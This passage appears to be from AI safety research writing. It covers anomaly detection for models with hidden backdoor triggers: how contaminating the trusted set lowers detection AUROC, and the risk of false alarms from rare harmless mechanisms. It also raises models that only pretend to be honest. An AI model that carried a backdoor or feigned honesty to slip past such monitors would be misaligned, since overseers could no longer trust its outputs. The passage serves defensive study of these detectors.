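Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the version of their method that averages over all trusted images fell from 0.984 to 0.931. That loss is fairly small. But if averaging keeps a trigger looking anomalous when 5% of the trusted images contain it, a harmless mechanism that only 5% of them use may look anomalous too.

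Developers could reduce false alarms by adding more varied inputs, such as real conversations from deployment, but they would then have to make sure that the model had responded to those inputs for acceptable reasons. Keenan and colleagues say that researchers need to trust both the outputs and the mechanisms that produced them. Many questions have answers that are easy to check, but a model that is only pretending to be honest also gives correct answers.
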